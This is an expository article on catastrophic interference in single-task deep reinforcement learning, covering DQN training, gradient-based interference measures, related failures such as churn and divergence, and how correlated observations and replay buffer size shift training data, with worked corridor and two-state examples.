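# Catastrophic interference in single-task deep reinforcement learning: why the training data shift when the task does not

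## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns and what its training assumes

Catastrophic interference occurs when training a neural network on one thing makes it abruptly lose something else it had already learned. Researchers usually study it by training a network on one task and then another. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it can also occur during a single task whose rules never change. The explanation depends on how such a program trains and what the usual training method assumes about its data.

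### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns by acting on an *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward* and the next state. For example, the environment might be a corridor of seven squares, numbered from left to right, where the state is the number of the agent's square. The agent starts every game on square 4 and can step left or right. Stepping onto square 1 gives a reward of 1, stepping onto square 7 gives a reward of 3, and either one ends the game. All other steps earn no reward.

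A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with a reward that arrives k steps after the first step multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight left from square 4 collects its reward of 1 on the third step, for a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Walking straight right gives 0.9² × 3 = 2.43.

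The *action-value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, so it depends on the policy. If the policy is always to go left, a step right from square 4 is worth only 0.66, because the agent then turns round and walks back to square 1. If the policy is always to go right, the same step is worth 2.43. The estimates of an agent that has explored only the left end of the corridor therefore give it no reason to go right, and it must take some random steps to find out whether the right end is better.

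The values of the best possible policy, written Q\*, satisfy the *Bellman equation*, on which most of what follows rests:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over any randomness in the environment. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. On square 5, stepping right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

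### The deep Q-network

A table of values would be enough for seven squares, but a video game has far too many screens for one. The usual solution is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs estimated values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such a network, which they named the deep Q-network (DQN), on seven Atari 2600 games. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and it had one output for each available action. DQN used the same architecture and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

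DQN learns by reducing this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \right)^2\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and Q_θ(s, a) is its current estimate. A *transition* (s, a, r, s′) records the state, action, reward and next state for one step of play. The *replay buffer* 𝓑 stores past transitions, and the expectation is an average over transitions drawn from it. The first two terms inside the bracket form the *target*, the number towards which training pushes the estimate. The target is *bootstrapped*, meaning that part of it comes from the network's own estimates. The weights θ⁻ are an older set; in most later versions of DQN they belong to a *target network*, a copy that the program refreshes at intervals. The *TD error* δ (for "temporal difference") is the gap between target and estimate.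 If the transition ended the game, there is no next action to value, so the target is r alone.

One step of training goes as follows, with the agent standing on square 5 of the corridor.

1. The agent acts. With a small probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and then held it there. Suppose the agent steps right.
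2. The program stores the transition (5, right, 0, 6) in the buffer. The Atari agent's buffer held the most recent million frames, with new ones overwriting the oldest.
3. The program draws a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer, 32 in the Atari experiments. Most of them come from earlier games.
4. It computes a target for each. Say that the batch includes (5, right, 0, 6) and that the highest estimate on square 6 is at present 2.0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. If the network's estimate for stepping right on square 5 is 1.0, the TD error is 0.8.
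5. It changes the weights so as to shrink the errors in the batch.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, write the last step out as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in B} \delta \, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

where B is the batch and α a small step size. Each estimate moves towards its target, and the calculation treats the target as a constant even though it came out of a network. Nothing in the formula refers to states outside the batch. Their values change all the same, because every state passes through the same weights. Often this is welcome: what the network learns on one screen carries over to similar screens, which is the whole reason for using a network in place of a table. The update contains no check, however, on whether the values elsewhere get better or worse.

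### Policy-gradient methods

A second family of methods adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent collects data by playing with its current policy, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. It then discards the data and plays again. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in each round.

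*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those whose reward is above the group's average more likely. This average replaces PPO's critic, a separate network that estimates values. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the language model.

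PPO and GRPO are *on-policy*, so they learn from data the current policy has just produced. Older data would bias the gradient, as *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) explains, so the standard algorithms discard it after each round. DQN can use a replay buffer only because it is *off-policy*. It learns the values of its greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, from transitions that older and more random policies produced.

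The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning is less sharp in practice. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the policy being trained drifts away from the one that collected the data during these passes. Researchers are still working out how far PPO can reuse data, and *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) examines when keeping older samples helps.

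### What stochastic gradient descent takes for granted

All these methods change their weights by stochastic gradient descent: they estimate the slope of the loss from a few examples and take a small step downhill. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) sets out the standard justification for supervised learning, where each example is an input x with its correct output y. One fixed probability distribution P generates all the examples, and training aims to minimise the average loss over P,

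$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\, \ell(h(x;w),\, y) \,\right]$$

in which h is the network, w its weights and ℓ the loss on a single example. If the program draws every example independently from P, the gradient on that example is noisy but correct on average. Any single step may go the wrong way. Over many steps the errors cancel, because all the steps descend the same surface. For a suitably bowl-shaped loss and shrinking step sizes, the expected distance from the minimum falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Neural networks have no such tidy loss surface and the guarantees for them are weaker, but the reasoning starts from the same two conditions: the samples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), and the correct outputs stay put.

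The i.i.d. condition also gives some protection against forgetting. Every kind of example keeps appearing at its usual rate, so if one update makes the network's outputs worse on some inputs, those inputs soon reappear and later updates correct them.

DQN meets neither condition, as Mnih and colleagues pointed out. An agent sees states in sequence, and neighbouring states resemble each other. In the corridor, for example, square 5 leads only to square 4 or 6. Drawing at random from the buffer weakens this correlation, but it cannot make the distribution constant, because the buffer holds the agent's recent experience. If the agent finds the small reward on the left first, it walks left in nearly every game and fills the buffer with squares 2, 3 and 4. Later, a run of random steps takes it to the right end, its estimates change, and it starts to walk right. Transitions from squares 4, 5 and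 6 gradually replace the old ones, so the training data change almost completely even though the corridor stays the same.

The targets also change during training, because they are computed from the network's own estimates. In supervised learning, the label of a photograph is fixed before training begins. In the corridor, the transition (5, right, 0, 6) had a target of 1.8 when the network estimated the value of the best action on square 6 at 2.0. Once that estimate has risen to its true value of 3, the same transition has a target of 2.7. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this bootstrapping from a changing network as the central difficulty of DQN.

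The guarantees in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* do not require strictly independent samples. They still hold when each sample depends on the earlier ones, and the paper's general algorithm even allows the current weights to influence which samples come next. However, the expected step, given everything that has happened so far, must still point downhill on the single objective. The corridor agent does not meet this condition. After a thousand games on the left side, its expected step reduces the error there but may raise or lower the error on the right. Training can still succeed without the guarantee, and DQN did learn to play most of its Atari games well. Violating the i.i.d. condition makes forgetting possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it happens and how badly.

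### Catastrophic interference in sequential learning

In the first such experiments, which did not involve reinforcement learning, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network in 1989 on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of them correctly.

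McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference to distinguish it from ordinary forgetting. People also forget old material when they learn something new that conflicts with it, but in Barnes and Underwood's classic 1959 experiments on word pairs, they forgot gradually. A network in a similar experiment lost the first list almost entirely. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists from the start, the network learned both without trouble, so the cause of the loss was the order of training, not a lack of capacity. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in several variants of such networks.

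These early figures come from a harsh test, which counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its correct value. A network could therefore fail completely while retaining much of what it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network needed to relearn the old material, and often found that it recovered very quickly. According to French, later work showed that some forgetting is more severe than this. French attributes the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise. The problem is not limited to the small networks of that period. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes it as still a striking weakness of deep networks.

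The typical experiment still trains a network on task A, switches to task B, and then tests it on A. Work on Atari games followed this design by treating each game, or sometimes each mode of a game, as one task, so forgetting could only be observed when the agent moved from one to the next. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argued that interference also occurs within a single game, but conceded that this is "in many ways counter-intuitive". In the older literature, French reports that when a domain is regular enough and the network has first trained on a random sample of it, new examples resemble the old ones and do little harm. One could reasonably expect the screens of a single game to be regular enough for this to apply.

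This assumption confuses the task with the data. McCloskey and Cohen's network failed because its training data no longer included the ones, not because the twos were called a new task. Liu and colleagues showed the same failure in a DQN agent, using a small environment with two separate rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent should head for the bottom-right corner in the first room and the top-left in the second, and its input always includes the room number, so it can tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved the agent from the first room to the second, and its performance in the first collapsed. A simpler learner that stored the two rooms under entirely separate features kept its performance in the first room, so the fault lay in the network's shared weights. The experimenters imposed this move, though. In an ordinary game, any comparable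 shift in the data has to come from the agent's own learning and behaviour.

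## What interference is and when it becomes catastrophic

Interference is the harm that a DQN update does to the network's estimates for states outside the batch. If the update is small, a short calculation shows which of those estimates it will make worse.

### Interference as a product of two gradients

Take two states, A and B, and suppose that the network trains on B alone. Write f(A) for its estimate at A, δ_A for the error there (target minus estimate), and J(A) = ½δ_A² for the loss. One step of gradient descent changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − α∇J(B). Over a small enough step the loss at A changes almost in a straight line, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

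$$J_{\theta'}(A) - J_\theta(A) \;\approx\; \nabla J(A)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; -\alpha\,\nabla J(A)\cdot\nabla J(B)$$

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define interference as ρ = ∇J(A)·∇J(B), the inner product of the loss gradients at A and B. A step that lowers the loss at B also lowers it at A when ρ is positive, because the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it at A when ρ is negative.

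Positive transfer and interference are therefore the same quantity with opposite signs. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) treats the two as a trade-off. If a network uses separate weights for separate inputs, there is no interference between them, but no transfer either. Bengio and colleagues use "interference" for both signs, while most researchers use it only for the negative one.

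The chain rule splits ρ into two parts that behave differently:

$$\rho = \delta_A\,\delta_B\,k(A,B), \qquad k(A,B) = \nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)$$

The second part, k, is the *kernel* of output gradients. It measures how much a weight change that raises the estimate at B also raises the estimate at A. For two similar screens of a video game, k is likely to be positive. Training on one screen then improves the estimate for the other if both estimates are too low or both are too high, and worsens it if one is too low and the other too high. Bengio and colleagues found that k stays fairly stable during training, whereas the errors change whenever the targets do.

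### Two states that share a weight

A linear estimator with three weights can show the arithmetic of interference. State A has the features (1, 0, 1) and state B has the features (0, 1, 1). To estimate a state's value, the estimator multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The weights start at (1, 0, 0), so the estimate is 1 for A and 0 for B. The correct values are +1 for A and −1 for B, so the estimate is already correct for A and has an error of −1 for B.

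The gradient of a linear estimate is the list of features, so one update on B with step size 0.5 adds 0.5 × (−1) × (0, 1, 1) to the weights, which become (1, −0.5, −0.5). The estimate for B is now −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is correct. But the same update also halved the estimate for A, to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because it changed the third weight, the only one that both states use.

The interference was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1, 0) give +1 for A and −1 for B. But the gradient at B contains no information about A, and it spreads the correction evenly over the second and third weights.

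The product formula does not predict this damage. The error at A was zero before the update, so ρ was zero too, and yet the loss at A rose from 0 to 0.125. The formula leaves out a second-order term, which for a linear estimator completes the account exactly:

$$J_{\theta'}(A) - J_\theta(A) = -\alpha\,\delta_A\delta_B\,k + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\delta_B^2\,k^2$$

The kernel here is (1, 0, 1)·(0, 1, 1) = 1. The table applies the formula to the case above and to two others in which the weights start at zero.

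| Starting weights | Correct values (A, B) | Errors (A, B) | First-order term | Second-order term | Change in loss at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1, −1 | 0, −1 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| (0, 0, 0) | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.625 |
| (0, 0, 0) | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | −0.5 | +0.125 | −0.375 |

The last two rows have the same features, kernel and step size, so the change from interference to transfer comes only from the difference in the correct value of B.

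### Damage to what the network already knows

Catastrophic interference damages a network that already performs well, so its errors are typically small, as in the first row of the table. In that case the first-order term vanishes. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) gives the general version for any smooth loss. The change in an old loss equals a first-order term plus a term for the curvature of that loss along the path the weights took. If the old loss curves steeply upward in some direction, a small move that way raises it even though its slope was zero at the start.

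Researchers who study sequences of tasks often keep only the curvature term. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) assumes that training on the first task has converged, so that its gradient is close to zero. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that long pretraining leaves a small gradient and the curvature term dominates. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested this approximation by training small networks on pairs of image-classification tasks and comparing the sizes of the two terms for the first task after twenty steps on the second. When the network had reached 97–99% accuracy on the first task, the first-order term made up 10–35% of the total. When it had reached only 78%, the share was 57% in one arrangement of the tasks and 23% in another.

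A reinforcement learning agent is probably closer to the half-learned case for much of its training, since its targets keep changing and its errors seldom settle at zero. Both terms then matter, so a method that controls only the first gives partial protection. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, describes projecting each update to be orthogonal to stored gradients of old tasks, which leaves a change proportional to the square of the step size. In the two-state example, the gradient at A is zero, so every update is orthogonal to it and the projection would not block the harmful update.

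### How researchers measure interference

One common measure of interference is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) computes it for a toy problem with two contexts and two actions, in which each context rewards a different action and the policy has one weight that serves both contexts. The gradients are multiples of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), so their cosine is −½ whatever the weights. One weakness of the measure is that it does not depend on the gradients' sizes. As the agent masters the first context, the gradient there shrinks towards zero, and so does the first-order harm that training on the second context can do, but the cosine stays at −½.

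Two tasks can also interfere when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. Ding and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Its mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage, 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 at the end. When they instead trained the model on all four domains together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero. They found that the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules of the network and agreed in others, and that these effects cancelled out in the overall cosine.

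*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient measures with the damage done by the next update, again in a language model. The cosine was positive in 9 of 16 runs, and some of those runs still suffered substantial damage. Two measures based on gradients at a single point correlated only weakly with the damage, at −0.19 and −0.22. A measure based on how the model's outputs moved over two successive updates reached 0.40, but its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so it may be little better. All these experiments involve several domains, so the numbers may not apply to a single game, but the reasons why a cosine can mislead still do.

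Liu and colleagues (2023) measure the harm itself. They compute the squared TD error on each transition in a separate sample of past transitions, before and after an update, and take the difference. The difference includes the curvature term, and computing it needs only forward passes through the network, whereas a gradient also needs a backward pass. If the environment is random, the squared TD error includes the variance of the target as well as the error of the estimate. If a target network holds the targets fixed, that variance is the same before and after the update and cancels out.

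The measure compares an estimate with the network's own target, which may be wrong. In the corridor, suppose the network's estimate for the best action on square 6 is 2.0, so the target for stepping right on square 5 is 1.8, and its estimate for that step is also 1.8. An update on some other square then raises the estimate to 2.3. This is closer to the true value of 2.7, but the squared TD error has risen from 0 to 0.25, so the change counts as interference. Liu and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they want to know whether an update works against the objective the agent is pursuing. Known results also bound the error in the values by the error relative to the targets.

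They build four quantities from this difference, each an aggregate of the one before:

1. *Accuracy change* is the change in the squared expected TD error for one state and action after one update.
2. *Update interference* is the average accuracy change over a distribution of states and actions, with negative averages set to zero.
3. *Iteration interference* is the average update interference over a stretch of training during which the policy stays fixed.
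4. *Interference across iterations* is the average over the worst tenth of these stretches.

The last step reflects earlier work by three of the same researchers and a colleague. In *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, Liu, White and colleagues (2020) observed that helpful and harmful updates can average out to nearly zero, while a few very harmful ones are enough to ruin what the agent has learned. The resulting score correlates with lost performance, though it can miss damage to a rare but important state. In the two-state example, the squared error rises by 0.25 at A and falls by 1 at B, so the average over both states is −0.375 and the update interference is zero. Because the averaging over states comes first, focusing on the worst tenth afterwards cannot reveal the damage to A.

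An agent can also lose accuracy without changing what it does. The 2020 paper therefore starts from a stricter measure, the gap in value between the best possible policy and the agent's current one, and counts an update as interference if it widens that gap. Users of the agent care about this gap, but measuring it requires playing many games after each update, which is feasible only in a simulator that takes little compute to run.

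### When interference becomes catastrophic

No agreed score on any of these scales separates catastrophic interference from ordinary interference. For Liu and colleagues (2020), interference occurs whenever an update lowers the accuracy at some state, which happens even with i.i.d. data. They call it catastrophic if it causes significant forgetting, which researchers typically see only when the data are correlated in time or arrive as a sequence of tasks.

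By this standard, the same update can be harmless in one training run and catastrophic in another, depending on how long training continues before the damaged states come up again and whether the agent needs them. Once the corridor agent has learned to walk right from its starting square, losing its estimates for squares 2 and 3 does no harm, because it never goes there. But if the same updates push its estimate for stepping right on square 4 below its estimate for stepping left, it may walk left in every game, which lowers its return from 2.43 to 0.81.

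Interference also depends heavily on how much of the network the tasks share. Kwapong trained the same kind of network on pairs of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. When each task had its own two outputs, accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points after the network learned the second. When both tasks used the same two outputs, it fell by an average of 35 points and by as much as 85. In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the first task fell from 99% to about 16% while the network learned the second within tens of steps. DQN has one output for each action and uses the same outputs in every state, so it is closer to the shared-output case.

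Even a large fall in performance can be quick to reverse. Ding and colleagues briefly retrained their language model on mathematics after its mathematics score had dropped to 57.66, and the score returned to 66.04, almost its earlier level. The weights had still held much of the skill. An agent in the middle of a game gets no such retraining unless the relevant transitions reappear in its training data.

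### Related failures

*Forgetting* is the accumulated loss over a stretch of training, while interference is the harm done by an update. With well-mixed data, there can be plenty of interference without lasting forgetting, because later updates repair the damage. A drop in return does not prove that either has happened, since an agent may temporarily give up reward to explore while its value estimates remain intact (Liu et al., 2023).

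*Churn* is any change in the network's outputs on inputs outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) measures value churn as the average absolute change in the estimates on a reference set that shares no inputs with the batch, so it counts helpful and harmful changes alike. In the last row of the table above, the update on B causes churn but not interference, because it moves the estimate for A from 0 to 0.5, closer to its correct value of 1. Interference can also occur without policy churn. If the estimate for one action falls from 3 to 2 while the estimate for another stays at 1, the first estimate may now be badly wrong, but the agent still picks that action.

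In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) describes *loss of plasticity*, under the name capacity loss, as a decline during training in a network's ability to adapt to new target functions. The two-state estimator had interference without this decline, since it learned B perfectly in one step. A network can also lose plasticity without interference. If all its hidden units have become stuck at zero for every input, it can still adjust a constant output but can no longer learn to tell states apart. If its output bias is also frozen, updates can't change anything, so they can't damage old estimates.

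Sometimes a network fails because it *lacks capacity*, meaning that no setting of its weights fits all the data. If A and B had identical features and opposite correct values, every update that helped one would hurt the other, whatever the order of training. A network can also lack capacity without any interference. A state whose features are all zero always gets the estimate 0, whatever its correct value, and training on other states doesn't change that. A practical way to test for lack of capacity is to train on all the data mixed together. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that drew one of four tasks at random after every episode, for two million steps in total. The agents reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task for half a million steps. If the same agents forget a task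 when they train on the four in sequence, lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

In *divergence*, the estimates grow without limit. The equations of Bengio and colleagues show how this differs from interference if one sets A equal to B, so that the question becomes what an update does to its own error. When the target includes the discounted estimate for the next state B′, and no target network holds it fixed, a small update on B shrinks the error at B only if

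$$k(B,B) > \gamma\,k(B',B)$$

If the condition fails, the update raises the target more than the estimate. Suppose that B and B′ share a single feature, with value 1 in B and 2 in B′, and that γ = 0.9, the reward is zero and the weight is 1. The estimate for B is 1, its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the error is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 raises the weight to 1.08, the target to 1.944 and the error to 0.864. The error keeps growing with each repeated update, even though the estimator is training on this transition. In the two-state example, by contrast, the targets are fixed, the estimate for the trained state ends up exactly right, and nothing diverges.

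### The two-room gridworld

The definition can be checked against the two-room experiment of Liu and colleagues (2023), in which DQN lost its skill in the first room and the simpler learner kept it. The simpler learner used *tile coding*, which covers the state space with overlapping grids, gives each tile its own weight, and estimates a state's value by adding the weights of the tiles it falls in. No tile covered both rooms, so the kernel between any state in one room and any state in the other was zero. Both terms of the formula are then zero, whatever the errors and the step size. *Distal Interference* (2024) makes the more general point that if a model's gradients at two distant inputs are orthogonal, training at one does not change the output at the other.

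DQN has no such separation. The agent's coordinates enter the network through the same weights in both rooms, so the kernel between matching squares is probably large. The correct values increase in opposite directions because the goals are in opposite corners. A high estimate that is right for a corner of one room is therefore wrong for the same corner of the other, and this combination of errors produces interference. The environment does favour tile coding. The two rooms need opposite policies, so little is worth transferring between them and the learner loses almost nothing by keeping them separate.

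In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues (2020) also returned the agent to the first room. The agent first trained there for 10,000 steps, enough to learn a nearly optimal policy, and then spent 70,000 steps in the second room, far more than it needed. They trained DQN with two common variants of gradient descent, Adam and RMSprop. After returning, the agent trained with Adam relearned the first room more slowly than a fresh network would have learned it, and the one trained with RMSprop did not recover the optimal policy. Tile coding again showed no interference between rooms.

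Forgetting alone would not make the agent slower than a fresh network, since a network that had lost everything would be back where it began. The agent may have had to unlearn strong estimates from the second room that were misleading in the first. It may also have lost some plasticity during the long second stage. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

Whether moving between rooms changes the task depends on how a task is defined. Formally, the two rooms are one environment, because the room number is part of the observation and the rules and rewards never change. This environment has 800 states (in the 2023 version), one correct value for each action in each state, and one best policy covering both rooms. If the observation left out the room number, matching squares would look identical but require opposite actions, and no network could get both right. Tile coding can represent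 both rooms at once when the room number is included, so conflicting requirements cannot explain the loss.

On the other hand, the rooms are not connected, and the experimenters decide when the agent moves between them. In training, this is hard to tell apart from the classic design with task A and task B. Riemer and colleagues define a task as a sequence of experiences from the same distribution, and by that definition the agent does switch tasks when it changes rooms. But by the same definition, the corridor agent begins a new task when it stops walking left and starts walking right, because the distribution of its experiences changes, even though no one has moved it and it is still in the same seven squares.

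## Non-stationarity in a fixed environment, beginning with correlated observations

Data are *stationary* if their distribution stays the same over time. The corridor agent's data are non-stationary because the squares it visits change as it learns. This is one of three ways training data can shift in a fixed environment.

### Three kinds of change

Write x for the input to an update (a state and an action) and y for its target. The chance that the program trains on the pair (x, y) at time t is proportional to a product of three factors:

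$$q_t(x,y) \;\propto\; w_t(x,y)\; d_t(x)\; p_t(y \mid x)$$

Here d_t(x) is the share of x in the available experience, p_t(y | x) is the distribution of targets for that input, and w_t(x, y) is the extra weight the program gives the pair when it draws a batch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual training method assumes d_t and p_t stay fixed.

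Each factor can change on its own. The inputs change when the corridor agent starts to walk right. The targets change when the agent's estimate for square 6 improves, even if it visits every square as often as before. The sampling frequencies change if the program starts to draw the winning step from square 6 ten times as often, even if the buffer's contents stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues trace these changes to four sources. Correlated sequences of observations and changes in the policy during learning affect the inputs. Bootstrapping affects the targets. Prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large TD errors, affects the sampling frequencies. None of the four requires a change in the environment itself, such as moving a line-following robot from a straight track to a curved one. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (Bagus, 2022) calls such a change environment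 shift.

### The argument in four premises

The case that interference harms an agent within a single task rests on four premises:

1. The training data shift during learning.
2. Updates on the states now in the data change the network's outputs for other states.
3. The network does not train on those other states often enough to repair the damage.
4. The changed outputs make the agent behave worse.

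The agent loses its skill only if four conditions hold: the data shift, updates on the new data change the estimates for other states, later updates do not repair the damage, and the changed estimates alter which action ranks highest. In the two-room gridworld the data shifted completely, but with tile coding the updates in one room did not change the estimates for the other. With well-mixed data, later updates repair the damage. If all four conditions hold, the agent's new behaviour leads it to different states, which shifts the data again. Zhang and colleagues describe a chain reaction of this kind that ends in a sudden loss of performance.

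The training data shift to some degree in almost every DQN run, and because the network shares weights across states, training on some states almost always changes its outputs for others. How much the agent forgets therefore depends largely on how soon it trains on the old states again, compared with how fast the network changes in the meantime.

### Correlated observations under a fixed policy

Temporal correlation is the easiest source to study separately because it remains when the policy is frozen. Suppose an agent with a frozen policy moves between two states, A and B, switching with probability 0.025 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, and the process that generates the data never changes, so the data are stationary. But each visit lasts 40 frames on average, and 46% of all windows of 32 consecutive frames contain only one state, compared with about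 one in two billion if the frames were drawn independently.

The *mixing time* of such a process is the number of steps after which the starting state barely affects where the agent is. If the agent is in A now, the chance that it is in A 90 steps later is 50.5%, so the mixing time is roughly 90 steps. Over a much shorter window, a long visit to B looks exactly like a permanent move to B. Bagus notes that an agent's observations are non-stationary on short timescales even in a stationary environment, and attributes this to exploration. The two-state process looks non-stationary in the same way even though its policy never changes.

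Correlation also reduces the information in a given number of frames. Suppose that the correlation between two frames falls by a factor r with every step between them. For large N, the variance of an average over N frames is then larger than it would be for independent frames by the factor 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r). The *effective sample size* is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

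In the two-state process, r is 1 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.95, so 1,000 frames give about as precise an estimate of a mean as 26 independent ones. An estimate of the share of time spent in A would typically be off by 10 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent frames. The gradient of the loss is also an average over frames, so the formula gives a rough idea of how noisy it is, though gradients may be more or less correlated than the frames.

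### How the order of updates affects the damage

The two-state estimator from the previous section shows how such a stream affects learning. Its first update on B corrects the estimate for B but lowers the estimate for A from its correct value of 1 to 0.5. The error in B is now zero, so while the agent stays there, further updates change nothing and the estimate for A remains at 0.5. If the updates instead alternate between the two states, each one halves the remaining error.

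| Updates so far | A and B if every update is on B | A and B if updates alternate, starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, −1 | 0.5, −1 |
| 2 | 0.5, −1 | 1, −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5, −1 | 0.875, −1 |
| 4 | 0.5, −1 | 1, −0.9375 |

When the data come from the slow two-state process, only the first update of each visit has any effect, so the error halves once every 40 frames on average instead of every frame. Correlation slows learning, but the estimator still approaches the correct values.

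Smaller steps reduce the damage only if they are small enough for the length of a visit. With a step size of 0.05, each update on B removes a tenth of the error there, and a visit of 40 frames still lowers A from 1 to 0.51. With a step size of 0.0005, the same visit lowers A only to 0.98. The estimator then averages over many visits and learns almost as if the frames were shuffled, but very slowly.

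Two features of this example limit the harm. One setting of the weights fits both states exactly, so the estimator does not have to compromise between them. The policy is also frozen, so a bad estimate for A cannot keep the agent away from A.

### Uniform replay and the size of the buffer

Replay breaks the correlation by changing the order of the data. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 so that an agent could learn from the same experience more than once, and DQN made it standard. A uniformly drawn batch seldom contains two frames from the same moment of play. In the two-state process, two frames drawn at random from the latest 10 have an average correlation of 0.85. The average falls to 0.31 for the latest 100 frames, 0.04 for the latest 1,000 and 0.00004 for the latest million.

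Shuffling does not add information, however, so a buffer of 1,000 frames is still worth only about 26 independent ones. It may easily contain 60% B and 40% A, and the batches then share this imbalance. A buffer has to be many times longer than the mixing time to represent the long-run distribution well.

The size of the buffer also determines how long old states stay in the training data. If the program draws 32 transitions at every step, it uses each transition 32 times on average before new data overwrite it, whatever the size of the buffer. With a buffer of 1,000 transitions, those uses fall within 1,000 steps of when the agent experienced the transition, but with a buffer of a million they are spread over a million steps, so the network keeps training on states the agent left long ago.

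Large buffers have drawbacks besides memory use. Bagus points out that they make the agent slow to react to change, because new transitions take time to fill much of the buffer. Zhang and colleagues add that a large buffer holds more transitions from policies unlike the current one, and that agents with replay tend to be very sensitive to buffer capacity.

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured this sensitivity on 58 Atari games by varying DQN's buffer from one transition to a million. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for the best average return of any method compared. DQN's median score was 0.67 with a million transitions and close to zero with one. Small and moderate buffers also gave poor results, and increasing the size did not always help. The comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation, because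 with a buffer of one the batch also shrinks to one. DQN then no longer averages over samples, and it uses each transition only once.

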